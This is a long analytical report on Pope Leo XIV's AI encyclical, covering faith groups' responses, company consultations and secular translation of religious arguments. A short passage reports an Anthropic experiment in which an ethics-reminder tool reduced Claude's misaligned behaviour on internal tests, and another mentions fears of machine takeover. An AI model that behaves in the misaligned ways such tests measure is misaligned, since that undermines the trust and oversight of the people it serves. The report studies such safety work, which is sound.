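David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, fears governments more than companies. Rude Vulture's *Venture Capitalists Are Unhappy With The Pope’s Anti AI Crusade* quotes him warning that oversight bodies could become tools for censorship and saying that competition among five leading laboratories was a better safeguard. Competition limits what one company can impose, since users can switch, but it also pushes every laboratory to move faster, and Leo is worried about speed too.

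In paragraph 106 he argues for a slower pace. Fortune (2026) described this as an appeal to developers, and to the politicians who regulate them, to slow down and reflect on what they are doing. The history of the European Union's AI Act supports his argument. Officials proposed the act in April 2021 and were still negotiating it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They then had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the act came into force in August 2024.

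Delay also harms people. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* describes a girl named Jorie who regained control of her muscles after an AI diagnosis led to a prescription for a common drug. It also mentions a Harvard program that searches nearly 8,000 approved drugs for new uses. Slowing the race to build larger general models need not hold up that specialised program. But general models are increasingly used for scientific work, so a slower pace would probably mean losing some cures.

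Leo's third concern is alignment, the technical work of making an AI system reliably follow the values its developers intend. Many researchers consider this the central problem of AI safety. In paragraph 107 Leo objects that making AI more moral does not solve the problem when only a few people decide what counts as moral. His objection can be spelled out like this:

1. Alignment makes a system follow whatever values its developers choose.
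2. A few companies now choose those values for hundreds of millions of users.
3. The better alignment works, the more faithfully the system applies their choices.
4. So success at alignment, by itself, gives more power to the people who choose.

Developers can reply that an AI nobody could steer would be worse for everyone, including people who had no say in its values. That makes alignment necessary, but Leo argues that it isn't sufficient. It is harder to say who should choose instead. Some governments would want chatbots to praise the ruling party. Users can reasonably choose a chatbot's tone or the religious tradition it advises from, but not whether it helps a stranger make poison. Subsidiarity suggests letting a Catholic hospital or a Muslim school decide what its own chatbot tells people about dying or prayer, while the law sets limits that protect outsiders.

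Some believers thought Leo had tried to do too much. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* called the nearly 43,000-word document a "sprawling effort". At that length it may reach few churchgoers, as happened with the American bishops' letter on nuclear weapons.

People who fear that AI could destroy humanity had a different complaint. *RTMH*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, welcomed Pope Leo's seriousness, but a reader regretted that he had not discussed the risk of extinction. The reader guessed that he left it out because a machine takeover is hard to reconcile with the Second Coming of Christ. This is speculation, and a simpler explanation is that Leo was writing about harms that the church's social teaching already covers, such as lost work and concentrated power.

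### The Rome Call

The Vatican had already asked companies for voluntary promises. On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies medical and technological ethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). Signatories accept six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. According to SpaceDaily, this means agreeing that AI must not discriminate against anyone and that someone must always be responsible for what a machine does.

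These promises were easy for Microsoft to make because they match, almost item for item, the six principles it had published in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Nobody inspects the signatories, and a company that breaks a promise faces no penalty.

The Rome Call named facial recognition as a technology that especially needed regulation, and in June 2020, just over three months after signing it, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. But IBM's chief executive did not mention the Call when he explained the decision. He cited IBM's own principles in a letter to Congress on racial justice, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

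Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call's signatories in 2023, according to IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics*. Leaders of Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian, Bahá'í and other communities signed it on 10 July 2024 at the Peace Memorial Park in Hiroshima (Holy See Press Office, 2024). The event's organisers included a Japanese interfaith group, a Muslim peace forum from Abu Dhabi and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics in Rome, presented an addendum on generative AI at the event, according to InDepthNews' *Religious leaders, academic experts and tech leaders discuss AI ethics for peace*.

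In a statement on the Rome Call's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), Dario Gil, then IBM's research director, said that delivering on the commitments was "of paramount importance". His example was the AI Alliance, which IBM had founded with Meta to promote open AI development, a goal that also suited IBM's business. Commitments that a Franciscan, a Shinto priest and Microsoft can all sign cannot be very demanding, but they are public, so critics can quote them when a signatory does the opposite.

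### What other faiths ask for

American evangelicals have tried to influence AI more than to slow it down. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, resolved to "proactively engage and shape these emerging technologies". It also urged leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use AI with care. The 2019 evangelical statement that accepted AI in war also said that only humans are responsible for moral decisions.

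In May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, went further in an open letter to Trump. They wanted powerful tools for curing diseases soon, but they did not want autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knew how to control. That October the Future of Life Institute, a secular nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban, which Benanti signed on to, would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Leo wants to slow down more kinds of AI than the ban would cover, but he has not asked anyone to stop.

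The superintelligence statement is about 30 words long, so its signers almost certainly knew what they were signing, unlike many of the clergy who backed Jeremy Rifkin's 1983 resolution on genetic engineering.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints mostly makes rules for itself. Its handbook, quoted in CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), allows AI as "a useful tool to enhance learning and teaching" but not as a replacement for divine inspiration. Principles it published in 2024 require the church to be open about its use of AI and to protect people's data. The church has also backed a university project to test how accurately language models describe religions, a modest request but one of the few whose results anyone can check.

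Muslim authorities begin by permitting AI, as in the Riyadh Charter and the Doha ruling of 2025. An organisation of governments issued the charter. Some of its members, notably Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are investing heavily in AI and had little reason to approve a call for a pause.

Jewish and Buddhist organisations have worked largely through interfaith projects. The Dalai Lama did bring scientists and Buddhist scholars together in Dharamsala in October 2025 to discuss AI, but they met to understand the technology, not to make demands.

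Many of these communities met companies at the first Faith-AI Covenant roundtable in New York in spring 2026, organised by the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities. Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended, as did Hindus, Sikhs, Bahá'ís, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saints. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who helps lead the project, hopes for a set of principles that companies will follow. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis cautioned that "religious communities see priorities differently".

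Shields told the Associated Press that regulation cannot keep up with AI and concluded that religious leaders should talk directly to the people building it. Leo also thinks AI is moving too fast for society, but he wants developers to slow down and governments to regulate. Shields's approach can work without any new law, but it depends entirely on the companies' goodwill.

### What companies did with the advice

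Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has courted religious leaders most openly. Beliefnet (2026) reported that in late March 2026 the company invited about 15 Christians from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business to its headquarters for two days. Staff wanted advice on Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic uses to train the model. By 19 May the company had consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

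Several guests left hopeful. One, writing in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), was convinced that religious traditions have a key role in deciding what it means for people to flourish. DZ Kalman, a scholar quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026), thought technology companies might stop seeing religious wisdom as "niche and divisive".

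Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes one experiment that came out of these talks. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had told the company that people behave better when they can turn to a mentor who acts as an outside conscience. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before consequential actions. When they built the tool into Claude's decision process, the researchers measured "markedly lower rates" of misaligned behaviour on several internal tests.

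Anthropic gave no figures when it announced this result, and it did not yet know whether the reminder itself helped or only the pause. A pause would be a small version of what religious writers want before irreversible acts. Anthropic also did not say that the tool had gone into any product, and the scholars who inspired it were experts on character and the brain, not necessarily clergy.

Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the Vatican when Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May. According to National Catholic Reporter (2026), Olah is an atheist, and Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah conceded that every leading laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed commercial survival, the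 research race, geopolitics, pride and ambition, and asked for critics "that the incentives cannot bend".

Olah asked the church to press for sharing AI's gains with poor countries, for which he said no mechanism exists, and to think about what a good life with AI would look like. He also asked for "discernment" about the nature of AI models, because his team finds internal states in them that function like joy, fear and grief, and he does not know what that means. Leo, however, wrote in the encyclical that AI systems do not feel joy or pain.

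### Do these meetings give companies moral cover?

Critics say that a company can use a church's reputation without changing what it does. A post on the University of Vienna STS blog noted that Olah was the only speaker from a technology company at the launch. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so it stood to benefit from an appearance beside the pope. The opening of UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) uses the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for dire warnings about a technology that work as advertising for it. An executive who asks the pope for moral guidance because his product is so powerful could be advertising it in the same way.

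Rumman Chowdhury, US science envoy for AI under President Joe Biden, called the outreach a distraction "at best". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that discussing how to make AI good assumes companies should build it at all. Some of the Christians at Anthropic's March meeting wondered whether the company was looking for political allies, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*. Anthropic had recently quarrelled with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

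Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist at the Markkula Center who attended the meetings, denies that they were "ethics washing". He thought the staff were sincere and said that religious thinkers would soon notice if the staff were faking. But he also remembers participants wondering what anyone would do with their advice.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz told Scientific American that it may make more sense to judge what companies do, whatever their intentions. A better test than sincerity is whether a company has given up something valuable because of what religious advisers told it. Anthropic gave up something valuable when it refused the Pentagon, but that dispute came before the March meeting, so the meeting did not cause the refusal. There is no public example since the meeting of a laboratory delaying a model or turning down a contract on religious advice.

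The charge of giving AI companies moral cover is weaker against the Vatican. Leo's document objects to a few people deciding an AI's morality. He published it with Olah as his guest on the platform, and did not soften it even though Olah's company, Anthropic, writes a constitution for its chatbot. Anthropic's consultation with 15 Christians doesn't answer Leo's objection, because the company chose whom to invite and decides what to do with their advice.

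### Did the encyclical change anyone's mind?

The best poll so far is by The Economist/YouGov (2026), which surveyed 1,604 American adults a few days after the launch. Sixty-five percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 75 percent did not trust it to make ethical decisions. The pollsters also asked about two statements that Scanlon attributed to the pope in *Poll*. Eighty-three percent agreed that AI does not feel joy or pain, and 61 percent agreed that people can embrace AI if they do not abandon their capacity for relationship and love.

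These answers do not show that Leo persuaded anyone, because the question did not name him and nobody had asked the same people before the launch. Many also agreed with optimistic statements, including 65 percent who thought AI would open up possibilities people cannot yet imagine.

Earlier surveys suggest that many people already held similar views. ACS Technologies, a church-software company, surveyed 1,500 Americans in March 2026 and found that Catholics accepted AI as a tool for ministry but not as a substitute for human contact, according to Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026). Jason Husser, director of the Elon University Poll, told the Herald-Star (2026) that North Carolinians surveyed in April strongly favoured teaching communication and empathy and limiting AI in schools.

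Nobody seems to have compared Catholics with other Americans before and after the encyclical, the method that gave the best evidence about the bishops' nuclear letter. Such a comparison would need larger samples than these surveys had. Catholics made up 21 percent of the ACS survey, or about 315 people, and two polls with that many Catholics could reliably detect only a change of about 8 points or more.

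### Did any government act on it?

Trump's administration was divided over the encyclical. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, praised it, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum criticised it, according to *'The Grand Humbling'* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter by an admirer of the pope. CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* argues that the church had connected AI with what it means to be human, which American politicians had failed to do.

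*Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) cites Catholic policy experts who said the encyclical was affecting talks in Congress and state legislatures on children's online safety and workers' rights. One was an official of the US bishops' conference, which lobbies on these subjects. Lawmakers of both parties had already been working on children's online safety for years, and the bishops had sent Congress their own AI recommendations in June 2025 (USCCB, *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*). No legislature has yet passed a law that its sponsors credit to the encyclical.

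The church's most direct influence on a government may have come through Benanti. In early 2024 the Italian government put him in charge of a commission on AI and the news media, and he also served on a UN advisory panel on AI. Governments do not have to accept such an adviser's conclusions, but he can advise them before they decide, whereas Flores's experts were describing reactions to a published text.

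Leo is still pressing legislators himself. On 21 August he asked the International Catholic Legislators Network to establish oversight of AI, according to Jersey Catholic's *Pope to lawmakers* (2026). The network's members can introduce bills, unlike the companies that signed the Rome Call, but in most countries they would need votes from colleagues who do not share their faith.

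## Can these arguments persuade people outside the faith?

Religious legislators who want support from colleagues of other faiths or none have to decide what kind of reasons to give. Political philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether it is fair for lawmakers to give religious reasons.

### Who should do the translating

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1997) started from the fact that free people will always disagree about religion and philosophy but must live under the same laws. He concluded that on questions of basic rights and justice, judges, legislators and candidates owe other citizens reasons that those citizens could accept as free and equal people. The Protestant reformer John Calvin's reasons for wanting to burn Michael Servetus for heresy fail this test, because Servetus could understand them but nobody could expect him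 to accept them.

Rawls took a stricter line in his 1993 book *Political Liberalism*, but by 1997 he allowed people to bring religious doctrines into political debate at any time, provided that "in due course" someone gave public reasons sufficient to support the same policy. The duty is moral, not legal, and it does not apply to sermons or newspapers. A bishop may therefore preach that God forbids autonomous weapons, but a government minister who proposes a ban must be able to defend it with reasons that don't depend on religion.

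Rawls left open who has to give the public reasons and when. He thought the American abolitionists had met the condition because their religious demands supported basic constitutional values. But the Constitution still protected slavery in their day, so "in due course" can mean decades.

The rule also applies to secular philosophies. For Rawls, a legislator who wants to outlaw homosexual relations because a philosopher has shown them to be unworthy is in the same position as one who quotes the Bible. By the same reasoning, a minister could not replace judges with software merely because utilitarianism, the theory that only total well-being counts, recommended it.

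Nicholas Wolterstorff, an American Protestant philosopher, objected that the rule burdens believers unfairly. Many believers think their faith should shape their whole lives, including their votes. If they must find a separate basis for their politics, they have to divide themselves in a way that most secular citizens do not. In *Rights and wrongs* (The Christian Century, 2008), he added that Americans do not agree on enough principles to settle basic political questions by appealing to shared ones. But he also said that anyone who wants to persuade people of another faith or none has to offer reasons those people find compelling. So even if Wolterstorff is right about fairness, religious bodies that want laws on AI still need to translate their arguments.

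The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* describes another problem for the view that every law needs a justification that each reasonable citizen can accept. The Egyptian Islamist writer Sayyid Qutb made a carefully argued religious case against a broad right to religious freedom. If he counts as reasonable, laws that protect that freedom lack such a justification. Defenders of the view can reply that Qutb would have accepted those laws if he had been better informed. But to show that, they would have to argue that his theology was wrong, and they want to keep theology out of politics.

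The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepted Wolterstorff's objection in *Religion in the Public Sphere* and proposed different rules for citizens and state institutions. Ordinary citizens may argue in religious language even if they can't find a secular equivalent. Parliaments, courts and ministries must use reasons that are open to everyone, and a parliament's presiding officer should be able to strike religious justifications from the record. Religious arguments must therefore be translated into secular terms before they reach parliament, and non-believers must help translate them. Suppose a rabbi says that a machine cannot be bound by the commandments. A secular engineer who follows Habermas would ask whether this also means that nobody can hold a machine responsible.

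Some critics would go further. The Immanent Frame's *An ideal of conscientious engagement* argues that religious and secular reasons should count equally, even when legislators use them. Calhoun's *Religion, Secularism, and Public Reason* (2005) points out that secular reasons also rest on culture and belief, so secular speakers should explain which of their assumptions others would need to share. For example, anyone who says the more accurate algorithm should obviously decide is assuming that accuracy matters most.

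Religious bodies already do roughly what Habermas proposes. The Holy See talks to Catholics about the image of God, but relied on the laws of war in its November 2026 paper on autonomous weapons. Wolterstorff's complaint about unfairness is weaker when believers choose to translate their arguments into secular terms, though they may do so only because they know governments would otherwise ignore them.

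### Dignity as the test case

Human dignity is the religious idea that has spread furthest outside the faiths. In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it "a useless concept" in medical ethics and thought the field could drop the word without losing anything. *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, from the President's Council on Bioethics, summarises her argument that appeals to dignity either repeat other principles or serve as slogans in place of an argument. For example, when a dying patient refuses a ventilator and her family asks the doctors to let her die with dignity, the family is asking them to respect her choice.

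The Council, which advised President George W. Bush, published its volume in 2008 partly to answer Macklin. The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked it in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, an essay in The New Republic. By his count, 15 of the 21 outside contributors either strongly advocated religion in public life or worked for Christian institutions. He also argued that ideas of dignity vary between times and places, that people readily trade dignity for other things (for example, when they have a colonoscopy), and that rulers use dignity to justify repression.

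Most of Pinker's examples concern composure or status, not the worth that religious writers mean by dignity. A patient in an open-backed hospital gown may feel undignified, but she is worth as much as she was in her own clothes. Pinker wrote that what ultimately matters is "respect for the person", and most bishops would agree.

His better argument is that dignity lets outsiders overrule choices that harm nobody else. In 1995 France's highest administrative court allowed a town to ban "dwarf tossing" in the name of human dignity, although Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by letting people throw him, wanted to continue. The case supports Pinker's worry, but it also counts against Macklin, because if dignity meant only respect for a person's choices, it could not conflict with Wackenheim's. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* makes the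 same point about voluntary slavery. Few people think voluntary slavery is compatible with dignity, as it would be if dignity were only autonomy.

In a reply to Pinker reported by Commonweal, the Catholic theologian Paul Griffiths argued that autonomy is no more straightforward an idea than dignity. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) reviews 15 years of debate and concludes that people use "autonomy" just as vaguely as "dignity". It also finds that dignity has protective and social functions that autonomy lacks.

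The idea of dignity seems most useful when people cannot choose for themselves. *Dignity as recognition respect* (Ryan, 2026) examines the cases of three British infants with devastating brain damage, Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup. Courts allowed doctors to withdraw life support so that the children could die with dignity. Respect for autonomy could not settle these cases, because the infants had never been able to choose. Ryan borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of "recognition respect", which means giving the morally important facts about someone their proper weight when deciding what to do. On this account, doctors respect an infant's dignity by taking seriously how vulnerable he is and whether treatment can benefit him.

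But the idea does not determine which facts are important. Ryan admits this and regards the flexibility as a strength. The drawback is clear in Alfie Evans's case. The judges thought dignity required an end to treatment, while Pope Francis publicly supported Alfie's father, who wanted to move him to a Vatican-owned hospital in Rome. Both sides accepted that the boy had full human worth but still disagreed about what to do.

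The same looseness has helped dignity gain acceptance in international law. In 1948, delegates left God out of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but kept dignity. *Is Dignity Still Necessary in Health Care?* lists later documents that also rely on dignity, including the two main human rights covenants and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Catholics, secular followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant and people with no theory at all could accept the word for different reasons. This makes treaties easier to write but leaves judges to settle the disagreements later.

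### Sorting the arguments

One way to test whether a religious argument can persuade outsiders is to remove its religious premise and check whether the conclusion still follows. Sometimes it follows just as firmly, sometimes only a weaker conclusion follows, and sometimes little follows at all.

| Argument | What remains without the religious premise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must answer for this | The same rule | No loss |
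| Irreversible acts need time | The same rule | No loss |
| A landmine cannot tell a farmer from a soldier | The same rule, already part of the laws of war | No loss |
| Creation is not ours to redesign | Caution about side effects | Needs the premise |
| Children should come only from the sexual union of a married couple | Very little | Needs the premise |
| No one may be killed as a data point | A strong reason for human judgment, which other lives can outweigh | Weaker |
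| Never kill the innocent, even to save more people | A strong rule with exceptions in extreme emergencies | Weaker |
| An embryo is a person from conception | Limits on research, such as the 14-day limit Britain adopted in 1990 | Weaker |
| Judging people takes a conscience and the freedom to show mercy | A right to appeal to a human being | Weaker |

The demand for time can persuade people outside the faith because it depends only on the fact that anyone can make mistakes. The Catholic objection to in vitro fertilisation relies on the belief that God gave sex within marriage a purpose, so it gives a couple who don't share that belief no reason to give up the child they want.

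The Vatican uses biology to argue that a new human organism begins at fertilisation, and an atheist can follow every step. But its embryo argument also depends on the claim that every human organism has full worth, whatever its abilities. The church bases that claim on the belief that humans are made in the image of God. Many secular philosophers instead base worth on consciousness or the ability to suffer, and they conclude that an embryo deserves some respect but not the rights of a person.

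### "Someone must answer for this"

Religious versions of this argument end with God, who in Islamic tradition judges the judges. Even without God in the argument, a person who loses her benefits needs someone to explain the decision and put it right. Habermas (2001), in *Faith and knowledge*, argued that everyday life depends on treating one another as people who can demand explanations, and that science cannot replace this. Courts hold companies responsible without appealing to theology, as the Canadian tribunal did when it made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake.

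Taking God out of the argument leaves its steps intact but removes a motive for acting on it. An official who believes that God will judge her has a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. A secular agency has to rely on audits, appeals and its officials' own decency.

### "Creation is not ours to redesign"

1. God made living things and gave them their natures.
2. People may use what God made, but they may not change its nature without his permission.
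3. He has not given permission to redesign it.
4. Therefore nobody may redesign it.

Richard Land of the Southern Baptist Convention, quoted in First Things, called altering life forms "a revolt against the sovereignty of God". That argument fails without God, because there is no sovereign to revolt against and nobody's permission is needed.

Habermas tried to save part of the idea for non-believers. In the biblical story, God makes human beings free, and because he is not one of them, creating them puts nobody in another person's power. If parents choose their child's genes to suit their own preferences, they take God's place, but they are the child's equals and have decided part of her nature without her consent. Habermas said people could understand this danger without believing in God.

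This is a serious argument, but a different one. It concerns relations between people, so it gives no reason against altering bacteria or mice. It also permits gene therapy for diseases that any child would want to be free of, as Habermas accepted. Religious writers have both borrowed from it and criticised it. *Knowing There Is No God, Still We Should Not Play God?* (2006) notes that his conclusions resemble those of many Christian theologians, but argues that his general theory cannot justify the central distinctions he draws.

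Believers also disagree about whether God has withheld permission. Rabbi David Saperstein helped lead the 1995 appeal against gene patents. According to the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, Saperstein also told a meeting that people living in God's creation have a responsibility to reduce suffering. Peters thought this was good theology and a reason to support the research. The argument against redesigning creation therefore persuades only believers who already think God has forbidden it.

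### "No one may be killed as a data point"

The religious form of the objection to letting a machine choose its victims rests on the belief that every person bears God's image. Because that image gives each victim immeasurable worth, the killing is wrong no matter how many lives the weapon saves.

Much of this argument can be made in secular terms. Recognition respect explains the wrong without theology, because nobody has weighed the fact that the target is a person. The phrase "however many lives" is harder to defend. If a commander expects shelling to kill 100 civilians in a village and autonomous drones to kill 20, someone who treats dignity as a value to protect as far as possible will send the drones, because the 80 people they would spare have dignity too.

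In *Human Rights in Judaeo-Christian Thought* (2009), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron described the same difficulty in the debate over torture. Torture violates a prisoner's dignity, but so does a bomb that kills ten thousand people. Waldron suspected that secular theories would struggle to defend an absolute ban on torture when it might prevent such a bombing. He argued that Jews and Christians treat dignity as something sacred that they may not count or trade. A believer could therefore reject the drones without having to show that doing so would reduce the total harm, and might have to reject the shelling too.

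Secular institutions can adopt absolute rules, however. The UN's 1984 convention against torture allows no exceptions, even in war. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court reasoned that the state would violate the innocent passengers' dignity by treating them as mere objects to save people on the ground. The judges did not appeal to God, though the constitution's preamble mentions responsibility before him.

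That ruling protects passengers better than it protects soldiers. The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only attackers, because attackers are responsible for the danger they create. An enemy soldier in a trench is closer to an attacker than to a passenger, though a strict follower of Kant would disagree. The secular argument therefore gives a good reason for a person to judge each attack, but it doesn't easily support the claim that a machine may never choose a soldier as a target, even if this would save many civilians.

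### What is lost

Translating religious arguments into secular terms may weaken their conclusions, and it can also lose religious ideas that are not arguments for a policy. "When sin turned into guilt, something was lost," Habermas told his audience in 2001. He meant the wish for forgiveness and the wish that the harm had never happened, which no compensation can satisfy. He thought non-believers feel this loss too. Refunds and an inquiry could do nothing for the two young men who killed themselves after receiving Robodebt demands in Australia. A religious community can at least offer their families words for repentance and the hope that the dead are not simply gone.

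Translators can also remove what is new in a religious claim. Waldron warned against looking for the nearest equivalent in conventional secular opinion, because a religious speaker may want to challenge that opinion. In his example, a Christian may respond to a plan to abolish almost all welfare by saying that people who neglect the poor are turning their backs on the Son of God. If a translator reduces this to "poverty is bad for the economy", lawmakers will hear a familiar argument that they can reject with economic figures. A better translation would be that the poor have a claim on everyone else, no matter how useful they are.

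Translating a religious argument into secular terms also lets outsiders check it, and its authors may discover that it proves less than they thought. Dropping the church's name may do little harm, since the 1987 experiment on religious leaders' influence suggested that the bishops' name did not make a message more persuasive.

### Do their own records disqualify them?

Waldron had hoped that the churches would lead the opposition to torture after the attacks of September 2001, but he found them late and hesitant. The Catholic bishops and the National Council of Churches praised the Senate for condemning torture in November 2005, three years into the debate. A Pew poll that October found strong support for torture among American Christians, especially Catholics, while secular Americans were more opposed. The belief that everyone bears God's image may support an absolute ban, but it had not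 led most believers to one. Some evangelicals did act later. Their March 2007 declaration against torture, which Waldron has written about, begins from the sanctity of life.

The longer record of religious institutions is also mixed. Papal documents of the 1450s authorised the king of Portugal to enslave non-Christians. The Southern Baptist Convention, founded in 1845 by supporters of slaveholding missionaries, apologised for its defence of slavery in June 1995, a month after Land called gene patenting a form of "genetic slavery". But religious movements were also central to the campaign against slavery, as Calhoun notes. This century, Russian priests have blessed nuclear missiles and their patriarch has supported the invasion of Ukraine.

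The Catholic Church has a better record on genetics than many of its critics. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed states to sterilise people whom officials considered unfit to have children. The only dissenter among the nine justices, Pierce Butler, was the only Catholic. Pope Pius XI condemned such laws in 1930, when many scientists and liberal Protestant clergy supported them.

None of this affects whether an argument is sound. Pinker complained about the religious connections of the Council's essayists, but he conceded that nobody can judge an argument by the motives or affiliations of those who make it. If a person must answer for every refused benefit claim, that remains true when a bishop whose diocese concealed abuse says it, though listeners may fairly ask him to answer for that concealment first.

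A bad record does more damage when the speaker asks for trust instead of offering reasons that others can check. An outsider can test the claim that irreversible acts need time without deciding what to think of the Vatican. But someone told that God has forbidden heritable changes to human genes has to ask how the speaker knows, and it then matters that earlier religious authorities were just as confident that God permitted slavery.

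## Do the lessons of earlier technologies hold for AI?

At the launch of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV called for AI to be "disarmed", with the church's campaign for nuclear disarmament in mind. He asked for AI to be freed from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death" (*Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Vatican, 2026).

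Paragraph 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas* explains more fully what Leo means by disarming AI. He describes an arms race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets that is economic and intellectual as well as military. He wants to end monopolies over AI and open it to public debate, and adds that disarming "does not mean rejecting technology". Unlike missiles, which are dismantled when they are disarmed, chatbots would remain in use.

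Leo also compared AI with nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone. The Holy See was a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and inspects nuclear power. His plan for AI therefore looks more like public supervision of nuclear power than the abolition of nuclear weapons. He acknowledges that the campaign for abolition has achieved little so far. The encyclical calls the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons an important step but warns that it may remain "largely symbolic" without the major nuclear powers.

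### What the nuclear comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with countless civilian uses, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes quickly. Governments also have no shared view of AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks nuclear history is still useful, partly as a record of what fails.

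In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A proposal to freeze AI development while American companies are ahead could look much the same to China.

Scholars disagree about how much to rely on the comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) starts from nuclear weapons because they provide the longest record of hostile superpowers making agreements that each could check. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that others think such analogies distract from what is new about AI. The critics are right that nobody can simply copy a nuclear treaty, but the conditions that made earlier restraint possible are fairly well known,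 and we can check whether AI meets them.

### Six features compared

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines attempts to control weapons from antiquity to the present. It concludes that governments accept limits when a weapon seems more horrible than useful and the limits are practical. Limits are practical if the rule is clear, few countries have to agree and each can see whether the others comply. The table uses these conditions and adds the visibility of victims, because survivors did so much for the landmine campaign. It treats AI weapons, AI decisions about individuals (such as refusing a benefit) and the development of ever more capable models separately, because the answers differ.

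| Technology | Military value | Cost of giving it up | Who can build it | Checking compliance | Victims | Line between allowed and forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Very high | Few states | Feasible with inspectors | Visible | Sharp |
| Landmines | Modest | Low for most states | Almost anyone | Partly feasible | Very visible | Fairly sharp |
| Cloned babies | None | Low | Skilled laboratories | Hard before a birth | None known | Sharp |
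| Autonomous weapons | High | High | Many states and armed groups | Very hard | Hard to identify | Blurred |
| Automated decisions about individuals | Very low | Moderate | Any large office | Feasible within a country | Identifiable, often unaware | Sharp on paper |
| Ever more capable models | High | Very high | A few companies | Possible through chips | Mostly in the future | Blurred |

Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important feature. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, yet most governments have given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, because no other weapon can replace them. Mines slow infantry, which most armies can do in other ways. Neither cloning babies nor refusing someone housing benefit helps an army fight. Autonomous weapons are valuable because they keep working when an enemy jams radio links. The most capable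 general models could help an army plan operations, maintain aircraft and attack computer networks.

**Losses from giving it up.** Giving up a technology can mean losing money, medicine or safety. A nuclear power that disarmed alone would risk blackmail. Most governments that renounced mines by treaty in 1997 lost little, though five European members later decided that they stood to lose more. Societies lose very little by renouncing cloned babies because infertile couples have other options. An army without autonomous weapons might lose to one that has them. A benefits office that stopped automating refusals would have to hire more staff, which is expensive but bearable. Halting work on more capable AI models would mean giving up cures and income, and each country would fear that a rival was carrying on.

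*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that arms control is harder to sustain when many actors can get the technology and when one actor's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat. Nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Guerrillas, by contrast, can make mines in a workshop, and many countries have laboratories that could attempt cloning. Some AI is also easy to get. Armed groups can fit targeting software to commercial drones, and any large office can buy a program that scores applicants. But only a few companies can train the most capable models, because training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips.

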